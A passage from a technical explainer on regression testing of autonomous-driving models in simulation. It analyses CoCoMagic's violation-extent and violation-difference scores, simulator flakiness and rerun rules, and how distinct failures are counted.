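The worse network therefore got the easier test, which would be a serious flaw in a comparison of two versions. If retraining made a network less accurate on ordinary images, the formula would widen the tolerance and might hide the regression the tester is looking for. Both versions need the same tolerance, which the tester could base on the reference version's error.

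### How averaging hides a short deviation

Suppose the relation is "same speed" and the tolerance is 0.5 m/s. At 95 of 100 matched points the two speeds are equal, and at the other five they differ by 8 m/s. The score is:

(5 × 8 + 95 × 0) / 100 − 0.5 = 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1

The formula records no violation. At ten measurements a second, the deviation lasts half a second, in which the car travels 4 metres more (or less) than it should. Near a crosswalk, 4 metres can be the difference between stopping in front of a pedestrian and hitting them. CoCoMagic treats negative scores as zero when it compares versions, so this run counts the same as one with no deviation.

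The result also depends on how long the recording is. If the tester keeps only the 50 points around the event, the average gap for the same driving doubles to 0.8 m/s and the score becomes 0.3, which is a violation.

For "speed should fall", good driving at one moment can cancel out bad driving at another. If the source speed is 10 m/s and the required fall is 20%, the car should do 8 m/s or less. Suppose it does 7 m/s at 90 points and 14 m/s at the remaining ten. The slow points score −1 each and the fast ones +6 each, so the average is −0.3 and the car passes, even though it drove faster than the source speed for a full second.

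Averaging may have hidden violations in one published result. One group of CoCoMEGA's relations required the steering to stay within one degree when fog or other weather changed, and none of the three search methods that the researchers tried found a violation. Yousefizadeh and colleagues suggest that InterFuser may handle weather well. That could be true, but if the score averages over a whole run of, for example, 30 seconds, a 10-degree swerve has to last more than three seconds to exceed the limit, and few swerves last that long.

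A tester can reduce the problem by changing the formula. The table applies five formulas to three invented runs of 100 points. In the "burst", speed is off by 8 m/s at five consecutive points. In the "steady error", it is off by 1 m/s at every point, and in the "glitch", it is off by 8 m/s at a single point. Every formula except the squared gap uses a tolerance of 0.5 m/s.

| Formula | Burst | Steady error | Glitch |
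| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average gap, minus tolerance | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.42 |
| Average squared gap | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.64 |
| Largest gap, minus tolerance | 7.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Worst average over any 10 consecutive points, minus tolerance | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Average of only the excess above the tolerance at each point | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.075 |

The largest gap detects the burst but doesn't distinguish it from the glitch, which might be one bad measurement or one badly matched pair. The worst ten-point average separates them well, but the tester has to decide how long a dangerous deviation lasts, and a long run contains many ten-point stretches, any of which might be bad by chance. The last formula keeps good moments from cancelling bad ones, but a single point even slightly outside the tolerance is then enough for a violation. For regression testing, the worst average over about a second looks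 like the best compromise, ideally alongside the overall average, because a steady error can matter too.

CoCoMEGA instead averages only over a "critical interval", the part of the run in which the relation should apply. For a pedestrian, this is the time when the pedestrian is close enough that the car needs to slow down, which can be calculated from the distances the simulator records. If the burst above fell within a critical interval of 20 points, the score would be 40/20 − 0.5 = 1.5. Restricting the average also prevents false alarms from the early part of a run, when the pedestrian is too far away for the car to need to brake.

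Someone still has to define "close enough", and odd behaviour outside the critical interval goes unscored. For weather, Yousefizadeh and colleagues use the whole run as the critical interval because the car should drive more slowly throughout, so the remedy doesn't help with rain. A perturbation that combines rain with a pedestrian, as in the intersection example, presumably needs the whole run too, which would again dilute the few seconds involving the pedestrian.

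### A large violation may be harmless

Yousefizadeh and colleagues call a case "severe" when its score is large, although a smaller error can do more harm. Suppose a car brakes at 5 metres per second squared for a pedestrian 11 metres ahead. From 10 m/s it stops after 10 metres, one metre short of the pedestrian. From 11 m/s it would need 12.1 metres, so it hits the pedestrian at about 3.3 m/s (12 km/h). An error of 1 m/s causes this collision, while an error of 8 m/s on an empty road might harm nobody.

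Other measures reflect harm more directly, and the most direct is a count of collisions. Minimum distance is the closest the car came to anything, and time-to-collision estimates how long two road users would take to collide if neither changed course or speed. DriveFuzz, a testing tool presented by Kim, Liu and colleagues in 2022, also scores driving quality, using signs such as hard braking, hard acceleration and sharp turns.

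The table shows which measures would detect four kinds of bad driving. The first is the intersection case from the revised CoCoMagic paper, and the others are invented.

| What the car does | Collisions | Minimum distance | Driving quality | Violation extent ("slow down by at least 20%") |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passes close to a pedestrian without slowing | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Slows by 25% but still hits the pedestrian | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | No |
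| Brakes hard for a vehicle that is far ahead | No | No | Yes | No |
| Ignores heavy rain on an empty road | No | No | No | Yes |

The last row is the best example of why metamorphic relations are useful. Nothing has gone wrong yet, and no measure of the follow-up run alone would suggest a problem. The car's failure to adjust is visible only when that run is compared with the dry run.

CoCoMEGA's speed relations would miss the emergency stop in the third row, because a stop satisfies their requirement that speed fall by at least 20%. Yousefizadeh and colleagues themselves use almost the same example, a car that slows abruptly for a distant vehicle, to show what ordinary safety measures miss. They note that such braking makes passengers uncomfortable and can lead to a rear-end collision. As listed, three of the relations require a fall of between t1% and t2%. The upper limit could have caught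 the emergency stop, but the experiments used only the lower one.

A tester can compute all of these measures from the same simulator runs, so using more than one adds almost no simulation time.

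## Comparing the scores of the two versions

A violation extent describes only one version, so CoCoMagic compares the two versions' extents on the same test pair to find out what the update changed.

### The violation difference

Yousefizadeh and colleagues define the violation difference for a source scenario s and a perturbation q as:

Diff(s, q) = |max(E_updated, 0) − max(E_reference, 0)|

E_updated and E_reference are the two versions' violation extents. max(E, 0) is the larger of E and zero, so it turns every negative extent into zero. Negative extents are passes, and Yousefizadeh and colleagues regard a difference between two passes as meaningless. The vertical bars remove any minus sign from the result, which suits their aim of finding situations where the driving has improved as well as those where it has become worse.

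There are four possible outcomes, shown here with made-up extents.

| Outcome | Reference extent | Updated extent | Violation difference | What it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both satisfy the relation | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | No change |
| Only the updated version breaks it | −1 | 2 | 2 | Regression |
| Only the reference version breaks it | 2 | −1 | 2 | Improvement |
| Both break it | 2 | 3 | 1 | An old fault that has become worse |

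When the correct answers are known, researchers call the second outcome a "negative flip", meaning an input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Counting negative flips would leave out the last row, where both versions fail, but the violation difference includes it because the extents measure how badly each version fails.

### The pedestrian at the intersection

In the intersection case from the revised CoCoMagic paper, the perturbation adds rain and a pedestrian on the crosswalk, so the vehicle's speed should fall. The original InterFuser slows down and stops at a safe distance from the pedestrian, while the retrained version keeps its speed and passes close by. The retrained version's violation extent is 1.14 and the original's counts as zero, so the violation difference is also 1.14.

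This case has an unremarkable score. In the revision, the average violation difference for CoCoMagic's test pairs was 1.35, excluding differences below 0.1. Driving past a person on a crosswalk without slowing is plainly dangerous, but a tester working down a list sorted by severity would reach this case only after others that might be harmless.

### Regressions and improvements get the same score

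Suppose the two versions had swapped roles, so that the original drove past the pedestrian and the retrained version stopped. The extents, listed with the original first, would change from (0, 1.14) to (1.14, 0), but the violation difference would still be 1.14. The swapped result would be a reason to release the update, while the actual result is a reason to hold it back. The search scores both results equally and uses simulations to look for both.

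Yousefizadeh and colleagues recover the direction later, when they analyse the finished test pairs. They give each pair a signed score, which is positive if the original version did better, negative if the updated version did better, and zero if there was no difference. Removing the vertical bars from the formula has this effect:

signed score = max(E_updated, 0) − max(E_reference, 0)

The original intersection case scores +1.14 and the swapped one −1.14. The researchers use the signed scores to learn rules about where each version of the system does better. For that analysis, the September 2025 version of the paper had 1,321 test pairs with a difference and 915 without, and the revised paper had 1,967 and 606. The pairs with a difference include improvements as well as regressions.

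A tester who cares only about regressions could make the search maximise the signed score instead. This would need fewer simulations, but it would also make the search less likely to find regressions that look like improvements under a poor metamorphic relation, such as the car that swerves for no reason in a clear lane. That is probably a reasonable trade-off for a quick check before a release. With more time, it is safer to search in both directions and examine some of the apparent improvements too.

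Averaging the signed scores would be a mistake because regressions and improvements would cancel out. Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, found a clear case of this outside driving. They tested V-JEPA 2, a model from Meta that predicts how a video will continue. Each of their 506 tests pairs a physically possible video with an impossible one, such as one of a solid object passing through a barrier. The model passes if its predictions fit the possible video better. Huo and colleagues ran each test under four settings that varied how much of the video the model used as context.

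They then changed the way the test software calculated the scores and left the model alone. The model now gave the right answer under fewer settings in 114 tests and under more settings in 100. Its overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 51.1%, so a team that looked only at accuracy would have welcomed the change. (The number of tests with a correct majority actually fell from 228 to 226. Accuracy rose because it leaves out tied tests, and there were now more ties.)

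### When both versions fail equally

If both versions have an extent of 2, the violation difference is zero. That is reasonable for regression testing, because the update doesn't seem to have caused the fault. But the fault remains, and CoCoMagic's search will move on to other test pairs. CoCoMEGA, which searches for the largest extent in a single version, would keep the pair. A tester who wants to know whether the updated version is safe, not just whether it is worse than before, also needs that kind of search.

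Two versions can also drive differently but have equal extents, because the extents are averages. For example, one version might approach the crosswalk too fast, while the other slows properly but accelerates before the pedestrian has finished crossing. If both averages are 2, the difference is zero even though the update has replaced one fault with another.

### Lost safety margins

A difference of zero can also hide a change when both versions pass. Suppose the reference version's extent is −3 and the updated version's is −0.1. Both satisfy the relation, so the formula turns both into zero.

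If the relation requires speed to fall by 1 m/s and both versions drive at 10 m/s in the source scenario, these extents mean the reference version slows to 6 m/s and the updated version only to 8.9 m/s. A car braking at 5 m/s² needs 3.6 metres to stop from 6 m/s and 7.9 metres from 8.9 m/s, so with a pedestrian 5 metres ahead, only the reference version could stop in time.

Clipping at zero affects the search as well as the final report. CoCoMagic rates each source scenario by the largest violation difference it has produced with any perturbation, and rates perturbations the same way. A scenario that has produced only extents of −3 and −0.1 gets the same rating as one where the update changed nothing, because both extents are clipped to zero. Slightly heavier rain or a nearer pedestrian might make the updated version fail, but the rating does not direct the search toward those changes.

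The V-JEPA 2 results suggest that such losses can be common. Of the 114 tests that got worse, 35 went from correct under all four settings to correct under three. Huo and colleagues point out that a comparison of majority verdicts would miss these, since the majority was right both times. It would also miss eight tests that went from one correct setting to none. CoCoMagic's formula could detect the equivalent of those eight, because it measures how badly each version fails, but it would miss the equivalent of the 35.

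It seems better to keep the clipping for the search and list the lost margins separately, which needs no extra simulations because CoCoMagic has already calculated both extents. Without clipping, the search would use the raw gap, which is 2.9 in the pedestrian example, but a larger margin isn't always better driving. Suppose a pedestrian is standing safely on the pavement. The reference version brakes from 10 m/s to a stop, which gives an extent of −9, and the updated version slows to 7 m/s, which gives −2. The raw gap is 7, so an unclipped search would rank this harmless change above the intersection case.

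In *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues (2026) show that margins can be useful after an update. They simulated driver-assistance software in seven vehicle models, with 224 tests that took about 59 hours to run. The software passed every test before the updates, so the pass/fail results could not be used to decide which tests to repeat first. Their tool, CRISP, records how close each test came to breaking a requirement and repeats the closest ones first. Over five updates, it was better at finding failing tests than a random order or an existing method. It works best when an update makes small changes, so that the tests closest to failure before the update are still the closest afterwards.

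CRISP measures margins against fixed requirements, such as a minimum gap to the vehicle in front. A larger gap is usually safer, but extra braking may just be overreaction.

The size of the required change also affects whether CoCoMagic detects a lost margin. If the tester raises the required fall in speed from 1 m/s to 4 m/s, the extents in the pedestrian example become 0 and 2.9, and the violation difference rises from zero to 2.9 even though neither car has driven differently. Once both versions break the relation, a further increase adds the same amount to both extents, so the difference stays the same.

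### Each version has its own starting speed

CoCoMagic scores each version against that version's own source run, so an update that changes how the car drives in the source run also changes the baseline for the test.

Suppose again that speed must fall by at least 1 m/s when a pedestrian appears. The reference version slows from 10 m/s to 6 m/s, so its extent is 6 − 10 + 1 = −3 and it passes. The updated version drives at 6 m/s with or without the pedestrian, so its extent is 6 − 6 + 1 = 1 and it fails. The signed score is +1, which indicates a regression, even though both versions drive at 6 m/s when the pedestrian is present.

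This may be a false alarm about a more cautious version, or it may be a real fault, since a car that always drives at 6 m/s may not have reacted to the pedestrian. The tester can tell which by choosing a source scenario in which the updated version normally drives faster. Changing to a percentage rule wouldn't help. If the rule required speed to fall by 20%, the reference version would still pass (6 − 8 = −2) and the updated version would still fail (6 − 4.8 = 1.2).

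The problem is likely to occur in practice. A version fine-tuned for dense city traffic, the revised paper's example, might well drive more slowly everywhere, and the test could then penalise it for not slowing down further.

The shift can also make a regression look like an improvement. Suppose the reference version drives at 6 m/s in both scenarios and fails with an extent of 1. The updated version slows from 12 m/s to 10 and passes with an extent of −1. The signed score is −1, which favours the update, but the updated car reaches the pedestrian at 10 m/s instead of 6. At the same braking rate as before, it needs 10 metres to stop instead of 3.6.

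### Looking at the speeds themselves

A tester can avoid most of these mistakes by looking at the speeds in all four runs as well as the scores. The speeds in the table are invented and given in m/s, and the required fall is 1 m/s.

| Reference, source → follow-up | Updated, source → follow-up | Extents (reference, updated) | Signed score | What the follow-up speeds show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
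| 10 → 6 | 10 → 10 | −3, 1 | +1 | Updated version is 4 m/s faster |
| 10 → 6 | 6 → 6 | −3, 1 | +1 | No difference |
| 6 → 6 | 12 → 10 | 1, −1 | −1 | Updated version is 4 m/s faster |
| 10 → 6 | 10 → 8.9 | −3, −0.1 | 0 | Updated version is 2.9 m/s faster |

The first two rows have the same extents, so a formula based only on extents can't distinguish them, but their speeds differ. In the first row, the updated car reaches the pedestrian much faster than before, which is the more urgent problem.

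The source runs of the two versions also need to be compared. If the updated version drives at 6 m/s on a clear, empty street where the old one drove at 10, the developers may have intended that, or the car may be slowing for obstacles that aren't there. If the updated car never moves in either scenario, its extent is 0 − 0 + 1 = 1, and the alarm looks like a problem with pedestrians even though the real fault is already visible in the source run.

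Another possible fix is to measure both versions against the reference version's source speed. The car that always drives at 6 m/s would then pass. But if both versions fail, the shared source speed cancels out, and the signed score is just the difference between their follow-up speeds. Ordinary differential testing already makes this comparison, and the metamorphic relation was meant to improve on it.

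Fixed limits are a better supplement, because they apply to a single run and don't depend on a baseline. Bombarda and colleagues require the car to stay at least 20 metres behind the vehicle in front and within one metre of the centre of its lane. Their real-world scenarios are mostly high-speed roads, where 20 metres is a modest gap, but every normal driver would break that limit in a queue at a city traffic light. A tester would need different limits for different situations, and writing them all would bring back much of the oracle problem. A few simple limits, such as a minimum distance to pedestrians, would still catch the intersection case and help to sort the other alarms.

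### What a difference allows a tester to claim

In their revision, Yousefizadeh and colleagues say that a violation difference is evidence about the property in the relation and doesn't measure whether a system is correct overall. The intersection case supports only the claim that, in that simulated scene with that pedestrian and that rain, the original InterFuser slowed down as the relation requires and the retrained version did not. Even this claim depends on getting the same result when the tester repeats the runs, since the same version can drive the same scenario differently each time.

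The rules that the researchers learned from the signed scores link some situations with pedestrians to regressions and at least one to an improvement, so this case doesn't show that the retrained version is worse with pedestrians in general. It also doesn't show that the original version is safe, because a car can stop for every pedestrian and still run red lights. Likewise, when the scores show an improvement, the updated version may still have faults that the relation doesn't cover.

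Huo and colleagues likewise treat a worse test result as a reason to investigate, not proof of a fault. Yousefizadeh and colleagues leave the decision to block a release to people, who must consider how serious the failures are and how much risk they will accept.

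## Repeating runs to rule out simulator noise

The intersection case counts as a regression because the retrained InterFuser drove past a pedestrian while the original stopped. If a second run could have reversed those results, the update may have changed nothing. A test is flaky when it passes on one run and fails on another with no change to the test or the software. Flaky tests are common in driving simulators, and they cause more trouble when comparing two versions than when testing one.

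### Why the same version can drive the same scenario differently

CARLA runs on Unreal Engine, a game engine, which is software that draws a video game's scenes and calculates how objects in them move. In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) point out that players want a fast, smooth picture and don't need the same actions to produce the same result every time. Game engines therefore give up some repeatability for speed.

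The physics engine is one source of variation between runs. It advances the simulation in small time steps, and in many games each step lasts as long as the previous frame took to draw. A busy machine draws frames more slowly, so it takes longer steps and calculates slightly different positions. CARLA lets testers fix the step length, which removes this cause of variation but not the others.

The engine also divides its work among many processor cores, and the tasks don't always finish in the same order. Because computers round their results, a different order can produce a different answer. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gives either 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on which two numbers the computer adds first. Chance and colleagues stress that rounding alone would give the same error every time, so the variation comes from the changing order. Other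 programs competing for the processor can also change the order.

Rendering also adds differences between runs. If the engine draws a picture between two physics updates, it may have to estimate where everything is, so the driving system gets a slightly different camera image. The system may then brake a moment later and reach a junction after another car has pulled out. Some driving systems also make random choices, but testers can usually control these by fixing the seed, which is the random-number generator's starting number.

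### How much the runs vary

Chance and colleagues measured the variation in CARLA without any driving system. They repeated each of six tests 1,000 times with a fixed time step, with cars and pedestrians following preset paths through a T-junction. They also ran other software alongside CARLA to load the machine. The table gives the largest standard deviation in any road user's position at any moment.

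| Road users | Largest spread, all data | Largest spread before any collision, at 75% load or less |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars that collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, with a collision | 59 cm | Practically zero |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | Practically zero | Practically zero |

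The researchers would accept at most 1 cm of variation between runs, so they advise keeping the load down and ending a test at the first collision. For CoCoMagic, Yousefizadeh and colleagues ran four copies of CARLA at once on one server, and it is unclear whether the server's load stayed below 75%.

Rare deviations are easy to miss when a test is repeated only a few times. In an early trial by Chance and colleagues, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three were off by more than 10 cm. At that rate, a tester who stopped after 100 runs would have about a 74% chance of seeing no deviation that large.

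A few centimetres may matter more when a driving system reacts to what it sees than when cars follow preset paths. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, tested TransFuser++, an end-to-end system that, like InterFuser, combines camera images with LiDAR. They used the same release of CARLA as the CoCoMagic study. They split the simulator's standard benchmark into 128 scenarios of about five minutes each, ran each scenario ten times and counted offences such as collisions and running red lights. The counts varied across the ten runs in 40 of the 128 scenarios (31.3%).

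In one of these scenarios, TransFuser++ met a red car at a four-way stop. It sometimes got through safely, sometimes hit the car and sometimes ended up in a deadlock with it. In the flakiest scenario, the self-driving car drove through a street barrier every time, but a bug made CARLA record anywhere from zero to five collisions. So some of the 31.3% is noise in the scoring rather than a change in the driving.

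The same researchers found a higher rate in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, where 96 of 220 scenarios (43.6%) were flaky. These were different scenarios, each with a dangerous event such as a car cutting in, so the higher rate doesn't show that the newer release of CARLA they used is worse. A step-by-step comparison of sensor readings and driving commands found differences between runs in all 220 scenarios. In 217 of them, the difference appeared within the first three sets of sensor readings, so most of the nondeterminism seems to start when CARLA sets up the scene. The offence that varied most was driving much more slowly than the surrounding traffic, so relations about speed may be especially vulnerable to simulator noise.

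*Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of flakiness. A test is "hard flaky" if it passes on some runs and fails on others. Its "soft flakiness" is the gap between its highest and lowest scores. Across five combinations of simulator and driving system, between 4% and 68% of tests had noticeably different scores when repeated, and between 1% and 74% were hard flaky. Soft flakiness is the bigger concern for CoCoMagic, because a violation extent that moves from 0.5 to 2 between runs is a failure both times but changes the violation difference by up to 1.5.

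The ranges are wide because flakiness varied with what the researchers tested. Tests of lane keeping alone were the least flaky, and the end-to-end system TransFuser was considerably flakier than the modular system Pylot. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports only 1% to 5% flaky tests, depending on the definition of a failure. The higher rates are probably a better guide for InterFuser, because it is an end-to-end system driving among pedestrians and traffic.

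### Why comparing versions makes it worse

One test pair needs four runs, and an unusual result in any of them can change the score. If each run has a hypothetical 5% chance of an unusual result, the chance of at least one in four runs is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

An unusual run can cause a false alarm even when it doesn't include the hazard. Suppose speed must fall by at least 1 m/s when a pedestrian appears. Both versions normally drive at 10 m/s in the source scenario and 8 m/s in the follow-up, so both pass. If a simulated van pulls out during the updated version's source run and slows the car to 6 m/s, that version's violation extent becomes 8 − 6 + 1 = 3, while the reference version's stays at zero. The result looks like a serious regression, although the updated version's response to the pedestrian hasn't changed.

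CoCoMagic's search adds to the problem because it favours the test pairs with the largest violation differences, which a freak run can produce. Amini and colleagues show how much this can matter by comparing random testing that ran each test once with random testing that repeated each test and kept the worst result. The repeated runs found between 12 and 888 more failures, some of which were presumably real faults that a single run would have missed.

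### CoCoMagic's rule for repeating runs

The revised CoCoMagic paper describes this procedure:

1. Run the test case once and calculate the violation extent.
2. If the extent is 0.2 or less, accept it.
3. If it is above 0.2, run the test case twice more and take the median, the middle one of the three values.

If three runs give extents of 1.4, 0 and 0, the median is 0 and the violation disappears. The average would be 0.47, so a single unusual run would still produce a violation. If the extents are 1.4, 1.1 and 0, the median is 1.1 and the violation remains.

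Yousefizadeh and colleagues then checked how many alarms remained after repeated runs. An alarm here is a test pair whose violation difference was above 0.2 after the first runs. The figures are from the revised paper and are for the main configuration of CoCoMagic's search.

| Relations | Test pairs | Initial alarms | Retained | Dropped | Share dropped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed should fall | 1,068 | 337 | 296 | 41 | 12.2% |
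| Steering should stay the same | 1,555 | 75 | 63 | 12 | 16.0% |
| Both | 2,623 | 412 | 359 | 53 | 12.9% |

Over all experiments, including those that used other search methods for comparison, 219 of 1,581 initial alarms (13.9%) dropped out. The steering relations may not really be noisier than the speed relations. They had only 75 alarms, and if three fewer had dropped out, their rate would have been 12.0%.

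When violations were counted separately for each version, 11.0% disappeared in the main configuration and 10.5% overall. Both figures are slightly lower than those for differences between the versions, as expected if a difference includes noise from both versions.

### What the 12.9% measures

Yousefizadeh and colleagues call the 12.9% a false-positive rate, but it is the share of initial alarms whose difference fell to 0.2 or below when the runs were repeated, or that proved invalid. An alarm can recur in repeated runs and still not be a safety problem, for example if the relation itself is wrong. An alarm also counts as retained even if its difference falls from 1.4 to 0.25.

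Some of the 53 dropped alarms may have been real. A car that fails to brake for a pedestrian on one run in five has a serious fault, but the rule will usually discard the alarm. The next table shows how often the rule would keep a violation, assuming the runs are independent and the violation is well above 0.2 whenever it occurs.

| Chance of a violation on each run | Reported after a single run | Reported under CoCoMagic's rule | Reported if the tester always takes the median of three |
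| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 20% | 7% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 38% | 50% |
| 80% | 80% | 77% | 90% |

If every false alarm came from a glitch that affects 5% of runs, the two extra runs would remove about 90% of them, and the 53 dropped alarms would imply that about six false ones remain among the 359. But the rule removes only a quarter of the false alarms caused by a glitch that affects half of all runs, so the number remaining could be much higher.

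Under this rule, CoCoMagic doesn't repeat a run if the first score is 0.2 or less, so it misses a violation when a faulty version happens to drive well the first time. The table's last two columns differ for this reason. At 80%, always taking the median of three runs would recover many of the missed violations.

This one-sidedness can create false regressions. Suppose both versions have the same old fault, which appears on 80% of runs. After one run each, their results differ in 32% of cases. The revised paper applies the 0.2 threshold to each version's violations, but doesn't specify whether a violation by one version also triggers reruns of the other. The share of false differences rises to 36% if it doesn't, because a version that drove well by luck isn't rerun, and falls to 17% if it does. Rerunning both versions whenever either one exceeds 0.2 is clearly better.

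### Other ways to separate faults from noise

Each alternative requires a different number of simulator runs. The counts below follow from the procedures, assuming that repeating a test case means running both of its scenarios again.

| Method | Simulator runs |
| --- | --- |
| One comparison without repeats | 4 per test pair |
| CoCoMagic's rule, rerunning only a version that exceeds 0.2 | 4, 8 or 12 per test pair |
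| One version against itself, on 30 test pairs with ten repeats | 600 in all |
| Statistical test with ten repeats | 40 per test pair |
| Predicting flakiness from one run | No extra runs, once the tester has training data |
| Two simulators without repeats | 8 per test pair |
| Testing two alterations separately, with ten repeats | 40 extra per alarm |

CoCoMagic's rule adds few runs because most test pairs never trigger it. Running all 2,623 pairs once takes 10,492 runs, and the 412 initial alarms add at least 1,648 more, or 16%. Running every pair three times would add 200%.

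A tester can measure noise by calculating the violation difference between two sets of runs by the reference version. Because both sets come from the same version, any difference is noise. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking at least 30 scenarios with ten runs each before the main experiment, which takes about 25 hours at five minutes a run. A test pair has two scenarios, so checking 30 pairs takes 600 runs and about 50 hours.

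The tester can use the result to choose an alarm threshold. If 5% of these self-comparisons differ by more than 0.6 (again, an invented figure), a threshold of 0.2 is too low. Comparing the updated version with itself is also useful, because retraining may have made its driving less consistent. The sample should include some test pairs the search picked out, because those are likely to be noisier than random ones.

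When outputs vary between runs, a metamorphic relation can apply to many runs at once, which is called statistical metamorphic testing. For example, the tester might require the average speed over ten foggy runs to be at least 20% lower than over ten clear ones, instead of requiring one foggy run to be slower than one clear run. To compare versions, the tester calculates how far the relation is violated, ten times for each version, and checks whether one version's values are generally higher.

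Osikowicz and colleagues suggest the Mann-Whitney test for comparisons of this kind. It ranks the scores from both versions together and calculates how likely chance alone is to produce a difference in ranks at least as large as the one observed. Three runs per version are too few to meet the customary 5% limit. Even if the updated version's three scores are all higher than the reference version's, a split that extreme in either direction occurs by chance in 2 of the 20 possible arrangements, or 10% of the time. With four runs each, the figure falls to 2 in 70, or about 3%.

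Testing all 359 retained alarms with ten fresh repeats would take 14,360 runs, more than the original comparisons. At the 5% limit, around 18 alarms could still look like regressions even if the versions were identical. The method is better suited to the few alarms that might stop a release. The repeats must be fresh because the search selected each alarm partly for its high first score. Ten runs have an 89% chance of showing a fault that occurs in one run in five, but only a 10% chance of showing one that occurs in one run in a hundred.

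Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise a flaky test from a single run. On three set-ups they reached F1 scores of 85%, 82% and 96% (F1 combines the share of flagged tests that are flaky with the share of flaky tests that are flagged). They left out TransFuser, the system most like InterFuser, because running it took too many resources. A tester would need many repeated runs to train the classifier, and might have to collect them again after an update.

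A flagged test still needs repeating. The 2022 test-selection study discarded its flaky tests, which is reasonable when building a dataset, but discarding them in a search for regressions would lose every fault that appears only some of the time.

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running each test in several simulators and looking for failures that they agree on. A random glitch is unlikely to occur in more than one at once. Agreement also helps to rule out a bug in one simulator, whereas repeated runs in CARLA would only reproduce a CARLA bug.

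Using a second simulator takes more work than the number of runs suggests, because the driving system has to work in both. Osikowicz and colleagues could not run TransFuser++ in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, without substantial changes. MetaDrive is far more repeatable than CARLA, with only 3 flaky scenarios in 1,000, but its scenarios have no pedestrians, so it couldn't confirm the intersection case. A real regression would also go unconfirmed if it depended on a detail that only one simulator reproduces.

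Delta debugging cuts a failing test down to the parts that make it fail. The tester removes a part, reruns the test and restores the part if the failure has gone. With a flaky test, the failure may disappear by chance, so the tester may keep a part that had nothing to do with it. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) addresses this problem in three systems, one of them a mobile robot, whose randomness comes from sources including the simulator and the control policy.

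In the intersection case, the tester would run the scenario with only the rain, then with only the pedestrian. Testing both versions this way takes four new runs, or 40 if each is done ten times. If the retrained InterFuser drove past the pedestrian in nine of the ten runs without rain, the rain would probably not be the cause.

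## Counting distinct differences

After repeated runs, the main configuration in the revised CoCoMagic study still had 359 alarms. These could reflect anywhere from one to 359 different problems, so the count is a poor summary of what an update changed.

### What goes wrong with a raw total

Early metamorphic studies of driving mostly reported raw totals. In their work on RMT, Deng and colleagues turned 942 road images into 3,846 altered ones using seven rules. The three networks they tested made 2,184, 1,314 and 941 abnormal predictions, meaning predictions that broke a rule. (They also asked human drivers whether these were real faults, which earlier studies had not done.)

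RMT made about four altered images from each original, so one difficult original could add several violations to a total. A single fault in a network could add many more. For example, VGG16 had 256 violations of the rule about replacing buildings with trees, probably all for the same reason. If the researchers had altered twice as many images in this way, VGG16's total would have risen by roughly another 256 with no change in the network.

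Totals from different studies are even harder to compare. DeepTest reported 6,339 erroneous behaviours across three networks, and RMT's three totals add up to 4,439. The two studies used different images, alterations and tolerances, so these totals can't be used to rank the networks or the tools. Dividing each total by the number of tests corrects for differences in how many were run, but it doesn't remove near-duplicates.

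An evolutionary search deliberately makes near-duplicates by slightly changing test pairs that have already scored well, such as by moving a pedestrian half a metre. In the September 2025 experiments, CoCoMagic also combined each source scenario with three perturbations, so one revealing scenario could appear in several test pairs. A search that found one fault early and kept varying the test that exposed it could therefore have a higher raw count than a search that found five faults once each.

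### Two thresholds

Yousefizadeh and colleagues therefore count distinct differences, which they call "distinct solutions". A test pair counts if it meets two conditions:

1. Its violation difference is above a severity threshold.
2. Its distance from every other counted pair is above a distance threshold.

"Distance" here means how unlike two scenes are. Raising the severity threshold removes small differences, and raising the distance threshold removes near-duplicates.

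### How far apart are two scenes?

It isn't obvious how to calculate this distance, because rain is a percentage, speed is in metres per second, and vehicle type isn't a number. One scene may also have two pedestrians and another none. The CoCoMagic paper describes its distance in words, but Yousefizadeh and colleagues give a full formula in their paper on the earlier tool, CoCoMEGA.

For a number, the formula divides the gap between the two values by the attribute's permitted range:

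d = |i − j| / (maximum − minimum)

For a category, such as the type of vehicle, d is 0 if the two values match and a fixed penalty of up to 1 if they don't. The formula then squares all the d values, adds them and takes the square root.

Comparing objects takes an extra step because their number varies between scenes. The formula matches each object in the scene with more objects to the most similar object in the other scene. It then adds up the squared distances between matched objects, treating moving and static objects separately.

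In this invented example, rain ranges from 0 to 100%, distance ahead of the ego vehicle from 0 to 50 metres, and speed from 0 to 10 m/s, and the category penalty is 1. Scene 1 has 80% rain and a pedestrian 10 metres ahead, walking at 1 m/s. Scene 2 has 30% rain, a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, walking at the same speed, and a car 40 metres ahead, moving at 6 m/s.

| Comparison | Squared distance |
| --- | --- |
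| Rain, 80% and 30% | 0.5² = 0.25 |
| Pedestrian in scene 2 with pedestrian in scene 1 | 0.2² = 0.04 |
| Car in scene 2 with pedestrian in scene 1 | 0.6² + 0.5² + 1² = 1.61 |
| Total | 1.90 |

The distance is √1.90, or about 1.38. Without the car it would be √0.29, or about 0.54. At a distance threshold of 1.0, the two scenes therefore count as different only because of the car.

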